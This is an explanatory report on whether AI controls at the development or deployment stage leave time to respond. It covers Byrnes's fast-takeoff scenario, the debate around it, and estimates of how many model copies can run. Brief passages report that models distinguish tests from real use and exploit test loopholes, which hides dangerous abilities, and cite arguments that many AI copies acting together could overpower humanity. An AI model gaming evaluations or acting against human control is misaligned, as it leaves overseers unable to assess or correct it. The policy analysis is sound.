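# Controls on AI before and after a model is finished, and how much time each leaves to respond

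## The stages of building an AI model and the argument about timing

Controls on artificial intelligence (AI) are the laws, permits and company decisions that limit what developers may research, train, test, release or run. Development-stage controls apply while a company is researching, training or testing a model. They include licences for large training runs and a company's decision to pause a run. Deployment-stage controls apply once the company releases the finished model or runs it at scale. They include rules on the data centres that run the model.

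Specialists in AI policy disagree about whether controls applied before or after a model is finished can take effect in time. Some argue that a finished model is only software, which an operator can copy onto existing computers so quickly that rules starting at deployment come too late. Others answer that wide use of a new technology takes years, that a company can hold back or withdraw a finished model, and that research is much harder to police than products. The dispute is mostly about frontier models, the most capable at a given time. It depends on how a company makes such a model and how much of the work outsiders can see.

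### From research to adoption

Work on a model begins with research on methods. A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units with adjustable connections between them, and researchers have to decide how to arrange the units and how to adjust the connections. This work can require few additional resources. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the inventors of the transformer, the 2017 network design behind most of today's leading models, needed about as much data and computing as researchers already had.

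Next, in the training run, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections so that the network makes fewer errors. Those strengths are called weights, and for practical purposes the file that holds them is the model. Training compute is the total number of calculations used in training, which engineers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, estimates that the main run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

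That run produces a raw model, which developers refine with further training on smaller, chosen sets of data and with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They alternate this refinement with tests until the model meets their specification. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that refinement typically took much less computing than the main run. But according to Bengio and colleagues, a growing share of recent gains in ability has come from this later training, and from letting a model compute for longer on each question.

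The company uses the model for its own work, such as programming, before release and sometimes instead of it. This stage is called internal use. Release means making the model available outside the company, to selected customers or to everyone. Many developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, which lets anyone with the necessary hardware run the model, and nobody can recall it afterward.

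Running a trained model to produce answers or actions is called inference, and running many copies at once is called scale-out. Scale-out needs no further training, because the operator loads the same weights onto more chips. The computing it takes is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the number of copies. Sastry and colleagues judged that inference already used most AI computing when they wrote. Adoption comes last, as people and firms rearrange their work around the product. Bengio and colleagues report that the leading systems have at least 700 million weekly users, and that more than half the population uses AI in some countries but probably under 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

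In real projects, these stages overlap. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the management of risks from AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own, into three stages: design and development, testing and deployment, and operation and monitoring. It adds that the risks are not confined to single stages. Bengio and colleagues class internal use of a model as a form of deployment, but a rule that takes effect only at release does not cover it.

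### What a regulator can observe

| Stage | What an outsider can observe | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Research on methods | Papers and published code | Unpublished ideas, and which idea will turn out to matter |
| Training run | Chips, buildings and power demand; training compute, if the developer reports it | The method, the data and what the model will be able to do |
| Further training and testing | Test results that the developer chooses or has to share | Most of the rest |
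| Internal use | Company statements, leaks | What tasks the model does, and with what permissions |
| Release | The product and its behaviour | The weights, unless the developer publishes them |
| Scale-out | Data centres, power demand, sales | Which model is running on which chips |
| Adoption | User counts, surveys, economic statistics | Much private use of open-weight copies |

In this table, visibility rises sharply at the training run, falls during testing and internal use, and rises again at release.

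The training run stands out because it depends on physical chips. Inspectors can count them, sellers can refuse to supply them, and only a handful of firms can make the most advanced ones. Sastry and colleagues stress that algorithms and trained models have none of these properties, since people can share them easily and one person's copy takes nothing from another's. An American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, relied on this difference when it required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The number of operations is still a rough guide, because it shows a regulator that somebody is training something large but not what the result will be able to do.

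Tests are supposed to fill that gap, but they now do so less well than before. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Internal use is even harder for outsiders to assess, because they know little about the systems that companies run for themselves. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes licensing the most capable models much as American authorities certify types of aircraft, lists unsanctioned internal use among the main ways a firm could get around the proposed rules.

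### The argument in premises

People who want controls to begin during development can put their case in three premises and a conclusion.

1. Most of the time before a dangerous capability appears goes into research that looks unalarming.
2. Once the software works, copying it is fast, because the chips to run it already exist.
3. Governments act on visible signs of danger, and they need months or years to do it.

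Therefore controls that start at deployment begin too late.

The transformer lends some support to the claim about research. In 2017 it was a better way to translate text, and a regulator reading that year's papers would have had little reason to pick it out. Steven Byrnes takes the claim furthest in *Foom & Doom 1*, where a new kind of AI reaches superintelligence (AI far better than humans in nearly every domain) before anyone has deployed it. But one example picked with hindsight cannot show that most dangerous research looks harmless. Also, a method that needs an enormous training run to become dangerous would first pass through the most visible stage in the table.

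A developer can run copies of a model soon after training it because training and inference both use specialised chips in large data centres, so the copies can run where the model was trained. If the developer had to build a data centre first, it could wait years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, an analysis by a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a lead time of four to five years for Meta's planned Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, and about two years for a 1.2-gigawatt campus in Abilene, Texas.

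There is older evidence that governments can be slow to act. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of a common drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress had favoured a drug safety law for some time but did not pass one until 1938. *Certified Safe* tells the story as a warning about AI. Federal inspectors responded faster than Congress, collecting the bottles well before the law passed. The length of a response depends on who is acting, what powers they already hold, and what the product is. The inspectors retrieved all the remaining stock of the drug, which nobody could do with published model weights.

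There is a reason for some of the slowness. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in ineffective or harmful rules, while one that waits for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed.

### Response window and response lag

Whether a control comes too late depends on two lengths of time. The response window (W) is the time between the first usable warning and the point after which intervention no longer prevents the harm. The response lag (L) is the time a company or government needs to notice the warning, decide and act. A control can help only if L < W. Even then, it may fail, since a government can act promptly and still ban the wrong thing.

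In a hypothetical case, a test result gives the first usable warning, and 60 days later so many people are running copies of the model that shutting some of them down no longer prevents the harm. This leaves a window of 60 days. If the government needs 200 days to notice the result, agree on an order and enforce it, the order comes 140 days late. The developer has the same 60 days and could simply switch off its own servers, provided it has not published the weights or had them stolen.

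All three premises are claims about these two quantities. If research looks unalarming, the first usable warning comes late; if copying is fast, the point of no return comes early; and if governments are slow, the lag is long. Supporters of the argument do not always recognize that a regulator who waits for a warning will not act during unalarming research either. Moving the control to an earlier stage therefore does not help by itself, but a rule that applies without any warning would.

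*Certified Safe* proposes a scheme of this kind. A firm that plans a training run above a set amount of computing must first obtain authorisation, for which it submits a timeline, an estimate of how the model's abilities will develop, and safety and security measures. During the monitored run, the regulator and the firm draw up requirements for legal deployment and the experiments that would show the model meets them. The firm carries out the experiments after the run, and only then can it deploy the model. A slow regulator therefore delays the firm, rather than leaving the public less protected as it would under a warning-based rule. The scheme's main weakness is the computing threshold, which covers harmless models, as *Certified Safe* admits, and can miss specialised models that are dangerous despite using modest computing, as Sastry and colleagues note.

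### Building data centres and running them

Public debate often confuses limits on building data centres with limits on what operators run in them. A limit on building, such as the proposed American moratorium on new data centres, affects how many chips can be housed some years from now, but existing data centres keep operating. Large sites are slow to build and hard to hide, so a government has ample time to stop one. A limit on what operators run applies to chips already in place, and could cover large training runs, mass inference or both. It needs inspectors who can tell what a given set of chips is doing, which is much harder than finding the building.

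Leahy and Alfour base their argument in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* on this distinction. Although they write for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for an international ban on developing superintelligence, they oppose a domestic ban on building data centres. They argue that as algorithms improve, existing data centres can run ever more powerful models, possibly including superintelligence, even if no new ones are built. They give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which may have cost about $43,000 to train originally, while an equivalent now costs about $73. Some of that fall presumably reflects cheaper chips, so the figure overstates the effect of better methods, but it is hard to dispute that better methods have lowered the cost.

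A limit on one input can also create an overhang, a stock of chips or methods that builds up while one step is blocked and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the block is lifted. Better methods accumulate if a government stops construction while research continues, and chips accumulate if it stops large training runs while construction continues.

### Where critics attack the argument

A reader commenting on *Foom & Doom 1* disputes premise 1, that the research looks unalarming. The reader expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody with a far bigger cluster would train a system able to automate large parts of AI research, giving people warning. One objection to premise 2, on fast copying, is that copies achieve little until people adopt them. This is a good reply about jobs and markets, but it works poorly for cyberattacks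 because an attacker needs no customers. A developer can also keep a finished model to itself, which counts against premise 2 as long as the weights stay private. Critics of premise 3, on slow governments, can point to powers that officials hold in advance and to companies that can stop their own systems within days.

The claim that research is harder to police than products challenges the remedy but none of the three premises. Someone could agree that deployment is too late and still doubt that any government can supervise ideas, which people share easily. Late controls can also still be useful. The second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of any one does less damage.

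## Steven Byrnes's scenario of a new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, published *Foom & Doom 1* in June 2025 and has added to it since. "Foom" is slang for a very fast rise in an AI system's abilities. His scenario is close to the hardest one for deployment-stage controls, because in it a small group reaches superintelligence with cheap hardware, little further research and no product on the market.

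Language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, play almost no part in Steven Byrnes's scenario. He doubts that they will ever reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly what humans can across domains. He expects somebody to reach it with a different learning method that works more like the human brain, probably in 5 to 25 years. He also expects such a system to be indifferent to human life unless researchers first solve problems they have no plan for solving. In an early 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates, he put the chance of disaster at about 90%.

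### The numbers

Byrnes starts counting when the new method still seems irrelevant to AGI. At that point it powers only toy demonstrations, or perhaps a niche product, and most AI researchers ignore it. He estimates that getting from there to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and 0 to 2 calendar years. At the low end, a single training run would be enough, perhaps within a week. In *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast in which AI systems take over AI research, the same progress takes millions of person-years of work.

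Byrnes guesses that the AI would need about one gaming graphics chip for both training and inference. He expects the method to need a thousandth of the computing that went into language models in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4, from that period, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so his figure comes to roughly 2 × 10^22, or one five-thousandth of the 10^26 operations above which the revoked American order required a report. A single gaming chip might need many months for such a run, but he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) and to train a system from nothing to adult human level in a couple of weeks.

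These are guesses, as Byrnes says. The hardware figure depends on his opinions about which calculations the brain performs, and he refers readers to his other writing, where he defends it.

### Why he expects so little research

Byrnes points to the human brain as evidence that a better method exists. The brain's design has to fit in our small genome, and evolution changed it little after our common ancestor with chimpanzees. Yet people with this same design invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes mainly credits the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he describes as more or less one learning algorithm running in about 100 million similar units. If he is right, there is a fairly simple learning method that nobody has found yet, and an AI built on it could learn a new job as a person does, without engineers preparing it for that job.

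The brain may show that such a method is possible, but not that the last stretch of research would be short. Byrnes's evidence for a short stretch is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Language models instead learn mostly by imitating what people wrote. This made them useful early, and Byrnes thinks it also limits them to roughly what people already know. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but going far beyond that level took more training and very little extra research. He expects brain-like AI to develop in the same way.

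Few people will care about a new method until it does something that language models cannot, and Byrnes thinks the method will be nearly finished by then. In the interview with Liron, he compared language models to aeroplanes and the new kind of AI to rockets. A new heat tile for rockets does not improve aeroplanes, so aeroplane engineers have no reason to notice it.

Finally, he challenges anyone who expects a gradual transition to name the obstacle that would make it gradual. The obstacle would have to allow the new method to do impressive things on the way to AGI, yet keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He cannot think of one. He argues that developers could quickly make a human-level system larger and faster, or copy it, and that if they got stuck, they could consult some 100,000 papers on how the brain works in detail, a kind of overhang in neuroscience.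 This argument is weaker than the one from AlphaZero, since one person's failure to think of an obstacle is weak evidence about a method that nobody has invented.

The argument does not need AI systems that improve themselves. Byrnes explains why with a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort and skill that go into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People who expect a sudden jump from language models usually assume high recalcitrance and even higher optimisation power, supplied by AI systems doing the research. Byrnes assumes low recalcitrance, so in his scenario an ordinary research team is enough to produce the jump.

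### Why nobody would deploy it first

Until the last two years, or much less, the new system would be worse than the language models on sale, so it would have few customers. Its developers could do without the revenue because their research would be cheap. Engineers would do better to spend their time improving the system than preparing the current version for release. Concerns about safety or ethics might also delay a release, as might the time people need to get to know an unfamiliar system.

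Most of this also applies to internal use. Byrnes thinks superintelligence may arrive while developers are still testing and exploring the system, before they give it any real work. A rule that starts at release or scale-out would then take effect too late. There would be at most two years to respond, and possibly only a few days.

The developers could respond faster if they understood what they had built. Byrnes can imagine one group with a long lead and well-kept secrets using that lead to test carefully. He thinks this would gain months at best, and he does not predict that any group will do it.

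### What he concludes for policy

Byrnes expects that once the method is public, tens of thousands of people or groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. Knowing where the large data centres are and what code runs in them would help governments only marginally.

Byrnes is no more hopeful about stopping the work earlier. The research he fears is done by people who play with small models and post papers and code online. He calls regulating that "a hell of an ask" and considers it too unlikely to be worth discussing. As a precedent, he mentions American export restrictions on an algorithm. They failed to stop it from spreading, and the courts struck them down as unconstitutional. Byrnes agrees that controls at deployment come too late, but his view gives little support to the conclusion that governments should regulate research instead.

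Byrnes thinks campaigns against language models could even help researchers who want to replace those models with something more powerful. These researchers can say that they dislike language models too, and many already describe their work as a contribution to safety or robustness. He sees slight benefits in some other measures, such as governments publicly assuring AI companies that they may cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law.

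The remaining option is to prepare, starting while the new method still looks obscure. Byrnes wants progress on alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims people intend) and on ways to test dangerous systems in isolation. He argues that developers could not leave this work to the new AI, because by the time it was good enough to help with alignment, inventing superintelligence would be easier for it. Tests of its abilities would also be less informative than tests of a fixed model, because a system that never stops learning may later work out how to do something it failed at during testing.

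### Research left and computing needed

Byrnes is pessimistic about government for two reasons, either of which could be true without the other. Governments will have little warning if little research is left. And if little computing is needed, many people can do the work and officials cannot see it.

| | Little computing needed | Much computing needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Little research left** | Byrnes's scenario. Short warning and thousands of possible builders. Data centre controls miss it, and only earlier preparation helps. | Short warning but few possible builders. Controls on large training runs can stop it if they are already in force. |
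| **Much research left** | Years of warning from weaker systems, but many possible builders. Data centre controls miss it. Society has time to prepare. | Years of warning and few possible builders. Controls during development and at deployment both have time to work. |

Suppose Byrnes is right that a small team could find the missing idea and then be only a few person-years of work from superintelligence, but the training run takes 10^26 operations instead of his 2 × 10^22. The team would then need a large data centre, or a partner that owns one. A licensing scheme like the one in *Certified Safe* would cover the run because of its size, even if nobody had recognised the idea as dangerous and there was only a week to respond.

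The scheme would have to cover every kind of large training run, because a law limited to language models would not cover this one. Officials could also approve the run by mistake, particularly if their only tests were designed for language models.

If the new AI takes little computing and much research to build, inspectors in data centres would find nothing. But people would see weaker versions for years before the dangerous one, and some would probably be on sale. Governments could study these versions and apply deployment-stage rules to them.

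A method can also move from the right-hand column to the left, because researchers usually learn to get the same result with less computing. Controls on large runs would then provide safety only for a limited time.

### The case for a slower transition

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes the best-known argument against sudden jumps. He argues that when a technology promises great profit, somebody normally builds a poor version before anyone builds a good one, and the poor version already changes the economy. In the gradual scenario associated with him, world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in valuable technologies are rare, but he lists a few exceptions, including wheeled suitcases and the original Bitcoin, which people could arguably have invented many years earlier.

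Christiano's side also answers that developers could use speed, size and copying before a system reaches human level, to make up for a method that is still crude. Byrnes replies that the transition will be gradual only if some obstacle is slow to fix.

In the comments under *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he expects a year or more of warning. An early version of the new method might need a thousand times as much computing as the brain uses in a human lifetime to match top experts, while already beating people at a number of particular tasks. Closing that gap would take researchers time. Until then, the method would need big clusters, and automated AI research on those clusters would provide the warning. Greenblatt also doubts that a simple idea is necessarily quick to develop. He says the core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet it took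 many years of research to get this far.

Greenblatt also interprets the AlphaZero example differently. He estimates that going from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much computing. If the starting point were ten H100s, a run of the same length would need 3,000 at the upper estimate. That is far fewer than the clusters behind leading language models use, but too many to run in a basement.

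MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* offers a rough guide to how long the phase of heavy computing needs would last. Its central estimate is that the computing needed to match an earlier model's ability will fall by a factor of 20 in the next year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. The time to close a thousandfold gap is log(1000) divided by the logarithm of the yearly factor, which gives about 2.3 years at a factor of 20, 1.3 years at 200 and 10 years at 2. Even the fastest of these rates would give more than a year of warning. But the rates come from existing models, and Byrnes expects researchers to make a brain-like method efficient while it is still a toy, in which case this phase could be over before anyone outside the field noticed it.

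Another commenter argues that because evolution works by small steps that each have to be useful, the brain's method may contain something like 20 innovations, each hard to find and each making an AI somewhat smarter. Byrnes answers that an AI with only some of them would impress nobody, because it would do nothing that language models cannot already do. His answer is consistent, but it makes his prediction of little warning depend partly on people being unable to combine the new components with language models.

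Greenblatt thinks developers would combine the new method with imitation, because the mixture would bring useful results sooner. Byrnes expects the imitation to get in the way. He says a person who automatically repeated whatever she heard would understand less than one who could stop and ask what it meant. He compares language models to the older Go programs, and the new method to DeepMind's AlphaGo and its successors, which overtook them. Greenblatt points out that this analogy fits his own view better, because it implies that language models would automate a substantial share of human work first, and that the new method would then pass the best humans over a year or two with vast amounts of computing. Byrnes had called the analogy imperfect, but Greenblatt seems to have the stronger argument on this point.

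Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with less than the equivalent of 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. This is not his probability for Byrnes's whole scenario, which allows up to two years. He gives about a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, there is a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress. He thinks people in AI safety somewhat underrate that possibility.

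Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* agrees with Byrnes that a new method could come soon but disagrees about what would follow. It estimates the wait from the age of the last comparable advance. If that was T years ago, the chance of another within t years is t / (t + T). The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally large advance within three years is 3 / (3 + 9), or 25%. But the article expects the leading companies to adopt the new method when language models stop improving, use their existing data centres for the computing, and continue to progress at about the same pace. This scenario is close to the lower right cell of the table, where governments have the most options.

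### What language models show about algorithmic progress

In their exchange, Byrnes asked Greenblatt what the improvements in language models had consisted of. Greenblatt answered that much of this was proprietary and poorly understood. The question matters because a long history of small improvements would suggest that a new method would also take a long time to develop, with warnings along the way.

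*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) examines how quickly language models are becoming more efficient. Byrnes quotes the usual estimates, which agree closely. Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, and others estimate a gain of three or four times a year. In July 2026 he added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* saying that the popular story of a long tail of improvements is somewhat misleading. He argues that, to the extent that it is true, it is because language models depend on huge amounts of data and computing, which brain-like AI would not.

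Independent research supports part of this. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much efficiency was lost. These innovations explained less than a factor of 10, and others from the literature explained less than another factor of 10, which multiply to less than 100 of the 22,000. A summary from the same group, MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the gains over the last decade to innovations that help more as training compute grows. Much of the apparently steady stream of inventions may therefore be the effect of building bigger models.

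That helps Byrnes, since it weakens the idea that every kind of AI must pass through thousands of small discoveries. But it also creates a difficulty for him, because if a brain-like method behaved the same way, its advantages would be slight on a gaming chip and large only on a big cluster, and the case would move to the right-hand column. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the pattern as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress won't work without limits on computing. Byrnes would answer that measurements on language models are not evidence about a different learning method. He may be right, but in that case the measurements don't give his own view much support either.

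A reader of an earlier version of Byrnes's post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, objects that Byrnes leaves too much out of his count of efficiency gains. For example, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lets a much smaller model match a larger one that lacks it. The reader would count that as a recent efficiency gain, which makes the stream of inventions look steadier again.

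### Evidence for and against Byrnes

Byrnes's central prediction is hard to test. He expects the new method to look unimpressive until it is almost finished, so ten years without impressive results would fit his account and the possibility that no such method exists equally well.

His doubts about language models are easier to check. He told Liron that they should struggle with a complicated programming language that somebody had spent a year inventing and never put online. They should also be bad at controlling an oddly shaped robot with a joystick after a month of practice, if they had no reinforcement learning for the task. His most ambitious example is a sealed box in which millions of language models spend thousands of years without new data. Humans in that position invented science, and he does not think the models would. A more practical test would be for a company to let a model start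 a new field of mathematics and see whether it was still building on its own ideas months later. If it was, Byrnes would lose his main reason for expecting another method to reach superintelligence first, although the low-compute method he describes might still exist.

Some evidence already counts against Byrnes's view. Liron cited measurements suggesting that models could complete tasks of up to fourteen hours, though the benchmark was close to its limit. Byrnes said he had never held a firm view on how far models would get, but would probably have been surprised by this.

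Greenblatt also treats investment in AI as evidence against the sudden scenario. People who expected a gradual transition predicted that weaker AI systems would attract enormous investment, and they did, while the sudden scenario implies no particular level of investment. He estimates that this evidence favors a gradual transition by about two to one. Someone who gave the sudden scenario a 50% chance should lower it to about 33%, and someone who gave it 90% should still give it about 82%.

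The best evidence about the new method would come from watching such a system develop. Byrnes would gain much credibility if a brain-like system on a few chips went from failing at ordinary office work to outdoing language models within months, after only minor changes, and would lose credibility if such a system earned money for years while still needing a large cluster. Neuroscience could also provide a test. There are dozens of conflicting theories of how the layers of the cortex work, and the simulations built on some of them are still toy models. If somebody found the right theory and the resulting program needed thousands of chips to learn what a child learns, the estimate of one gaming chip would be wrong even if the estimate of 30 person-years was right. The chip estimate matters more to a government deciding whether to monitor data centres.

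## From one finished model to mass use

The AI that Byrnes imagines would run on one gaming chip, so anyone with the program could start copies almost anywhere. Today's leading models need far larger machines, so the number of copies depends on how many machines the operator has. A company can switch thousands of chips to a new model within days, but people and firms take much longer to adapt their work to it.

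### Counting copies

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces of words that average about three-quarters of an English word. To produce one token, a model does roughly two operations for each of its parameters (another word for its weights): one multiplication and one addition. Learning from one token takes about six operations per parameter, because the training algorithm also has to work out how to change each one. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

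training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

compute for each token produced ≈ 2 × N

tokens the training compute could produce ≈ 6ND / 2N = 3D

Because the model's size cancels out, the chips that trained it on D tokens could generate about 3D tokens in the same time.

Suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. The same chips could then generate 45 trillion tokens in 100 days, or about 5.2 million a second. If each copy generates 50 tokens a second, the company could run about 104,000 copies at once.

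A copy here means one stream of work, and a single loaded set of weights can serve many streams. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) examines Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Its weights take up about 500 gigabytes, which a fast data-centre network can move in minutes. In theory, one rack of 72 Nvidia chips can serve about 870 users of this model at once before adding more users stops raising its total output. Chips therefore limit the number of copies, since copying the file is easy.

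The 2024 essay *Counting AGIs* retraces a similar calculation for GPT-4 by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. He assumed 115 days of training and 10 tokens a second for each copy, and arrived at 300,000 copies. The short formula gives the same answer, since his other assumptions imply about 10 trillion training tokens. He expected each of the next two generations to use ten times as much data as the one before, and therefore to start with 3 million and 30 million copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also writes of "millions of instances" running on the training hardware at 10 to 100 times human speed.

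### What raises or lowers the number

Each row of this table changes one thing in the illustrative example.

| Change | Copies at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|
| None | 104,000 |
| The chips reach 10% of their peak speed when serving, against 40% in training | 26,000 |
| Each request has 128,000 tokens of input instead of 8,000 | 2,600 |
| Reinforcement learning doubles the training compute, on twice as many chips | 208,000 |
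| The company uses 17 times as many chips as the training run did | 1.8 million |

Chips usually work less efficiently when they serve a model than when they train it, but the formula assumes no difference. In training, a chip processes many tokens together. When a model writes, it produces one token at a time, and the chip fetches the weights from memory for each one. Operators serve many users in one batch so that they can share each fetch, but the chips still spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, assumes that serving uses only 5% to 30% of the chips' peak speed.

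Long inputs make this worse. The chip has to process the whole input before the model starts generating output, then keep the results in memory and read them for every new token. Epoch AI calculated how fast all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, they could generate 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could generate 500 million, a fortieth as many. Memory can also fill up, which leaves both the calculating units and the data channels partly idle, according to *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026). The low figures are the relevant ones for agents, because a coding agent may run for hundreds of turns, as Artificial Analysis notes, and its input grows as it works. An operator can avoid some of the repeated processing by storing the processed input between turns, but this takes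 more memory.

Reinforcement learning adds training compute that the formula leaves out. If the company buys twice the chips to finish in the same 100 days, it can then run twice as many copies. If it keeps the same chips and trains for 200 days, it can still run only 104,000.

The parameter count cancels only if the model uses the same parameters in training and in use. Many large models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token. With training compute held fixed, *Counting AGIs* estimates about 52,000 copies of GPT-4 if all its parameters are active and about 518,000 if a tenth are.

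The last row of the table matters most because a leading company owns many more chips than one training run needs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If the illustrative run had used 100,000 H100s, OpenAI's whole fleet could run 17 times as many copies as the training chips alone. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. That would be enough to run about 16 million copies.

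No developer could get all of that at once. *Counting AGIs* predicts that rival companies will hold on to their chips and that governments will keep outsiders away from theirs. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page. A company whose model could do any remote job could afford to outbid almost anyone else to rent the rest. Existing rental contracts would slow it down, as would the time its customers took to decide what to buy.

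Those chips are also already in use. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens grows about 3.4 times a year, while demand, based on rough indicators, grows about tenfold. A developer that wants 100,000 copies of a new model will mostly have to take chips from an old one. It can do that quickly, since the old model's users are often the new model's first customers. After the switch, the number of copies can grow only as fast as chips and efficiency allow. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the capacity to run agents grew faster than raw computing capacity.

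Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents at once, running today's most capable models. Li and Bye (2026) point out in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that these agents could easily work more hours than all American knowledge workers do now, though slow data-centre construction could delay them.

Converting these figures into a number of human workers requires an estimate of how many tokens a day's work takes. Epoch AI estimates that a person who thinks at 380 words a minute processes about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person one hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a day's work. At GPT-5's rate, the 450 billion tokens in the example would do the daily work of about 56,000 to 560,000 people, but only on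 tasks the model can do. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's fleet in 2025 was equivalent to 7 million people on such tasks, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

### Karnofsky's estimate from 2022

In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued on his blog Cold Takes that AI systems no cleverer than people could still overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they acted together. He wrote in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that whoever built the first such system could use the computing power that had trained it to run several hundred million copies for a year each, a number equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

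Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which compared AI systems with the brain, and he assumed the AI would arrive around 2036. Training would take 10^30 operations, and running one copy would take 10^14 operations a second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The illustrative example gives 104,000 copies for 100 days, which is about 28,500 years of work in total.

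The gap of roughly 11,000 arises because he assumed so much training for a system that takes little compute to run. At 50 tokens a second, the compute he assumed for running it fits a model with a trillion parameters. Training that model with 10^30 operations would take about 170,000 trillion tokens, against 15 trillion in the example. Developers of language models have instead enlarged the models along with the data. His estimate is therefore a poor guide to what one training cluster can do today. Epoch AI's forecast for 2027 comes close to his total, but it counts chips all over the world, not only those that trained the model.

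### Ord's reply

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* assumes that running a model costs far less than training it. The philosopher Toby Ord questions this assumption in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He wrote it soon after OpenAI introduced o1, a model that improves its answers by reasoning at length first. If developers keep improving models this way, the best performance will need far more inference per task, and the first human-level systems will be few and expensive.

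By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference improves a model about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute (10^0.7 ≈ 5), so a hundredfold increase in inference is equivalent to about 25 times the training compute. With 100 times the tokens per task, the chips in the example still write 450 billion tokens a day, but the 104,000 copies do only as much work as 1,040 did before. If the company had instead used 25 times the training compute, split evenly between a larger model and more data, it would have five times the data and a much larger cluster, and could run about 520,000 copies. Two equally capable models could therefore differ 500-fold in how much work they can do on their first day.

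The price also rises with the number of tokens used. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 could do an hour of debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. If it needed 100 times as many tokens, it would cost $100 to $1,000, and the engineer would usually be cheaper. Ord suggests that while human-level systems are this expensive, researchers could study them and show them to political leaders before they transform society. Expensive inference therefore lengthens the response window, because the warning comes while mass use is still unaffordable.

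The extra time may be short. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a hundredfold cost disadvantage would disappear in about 1.8 years. That would be enough time for an emergency order but barely enough for a new law.

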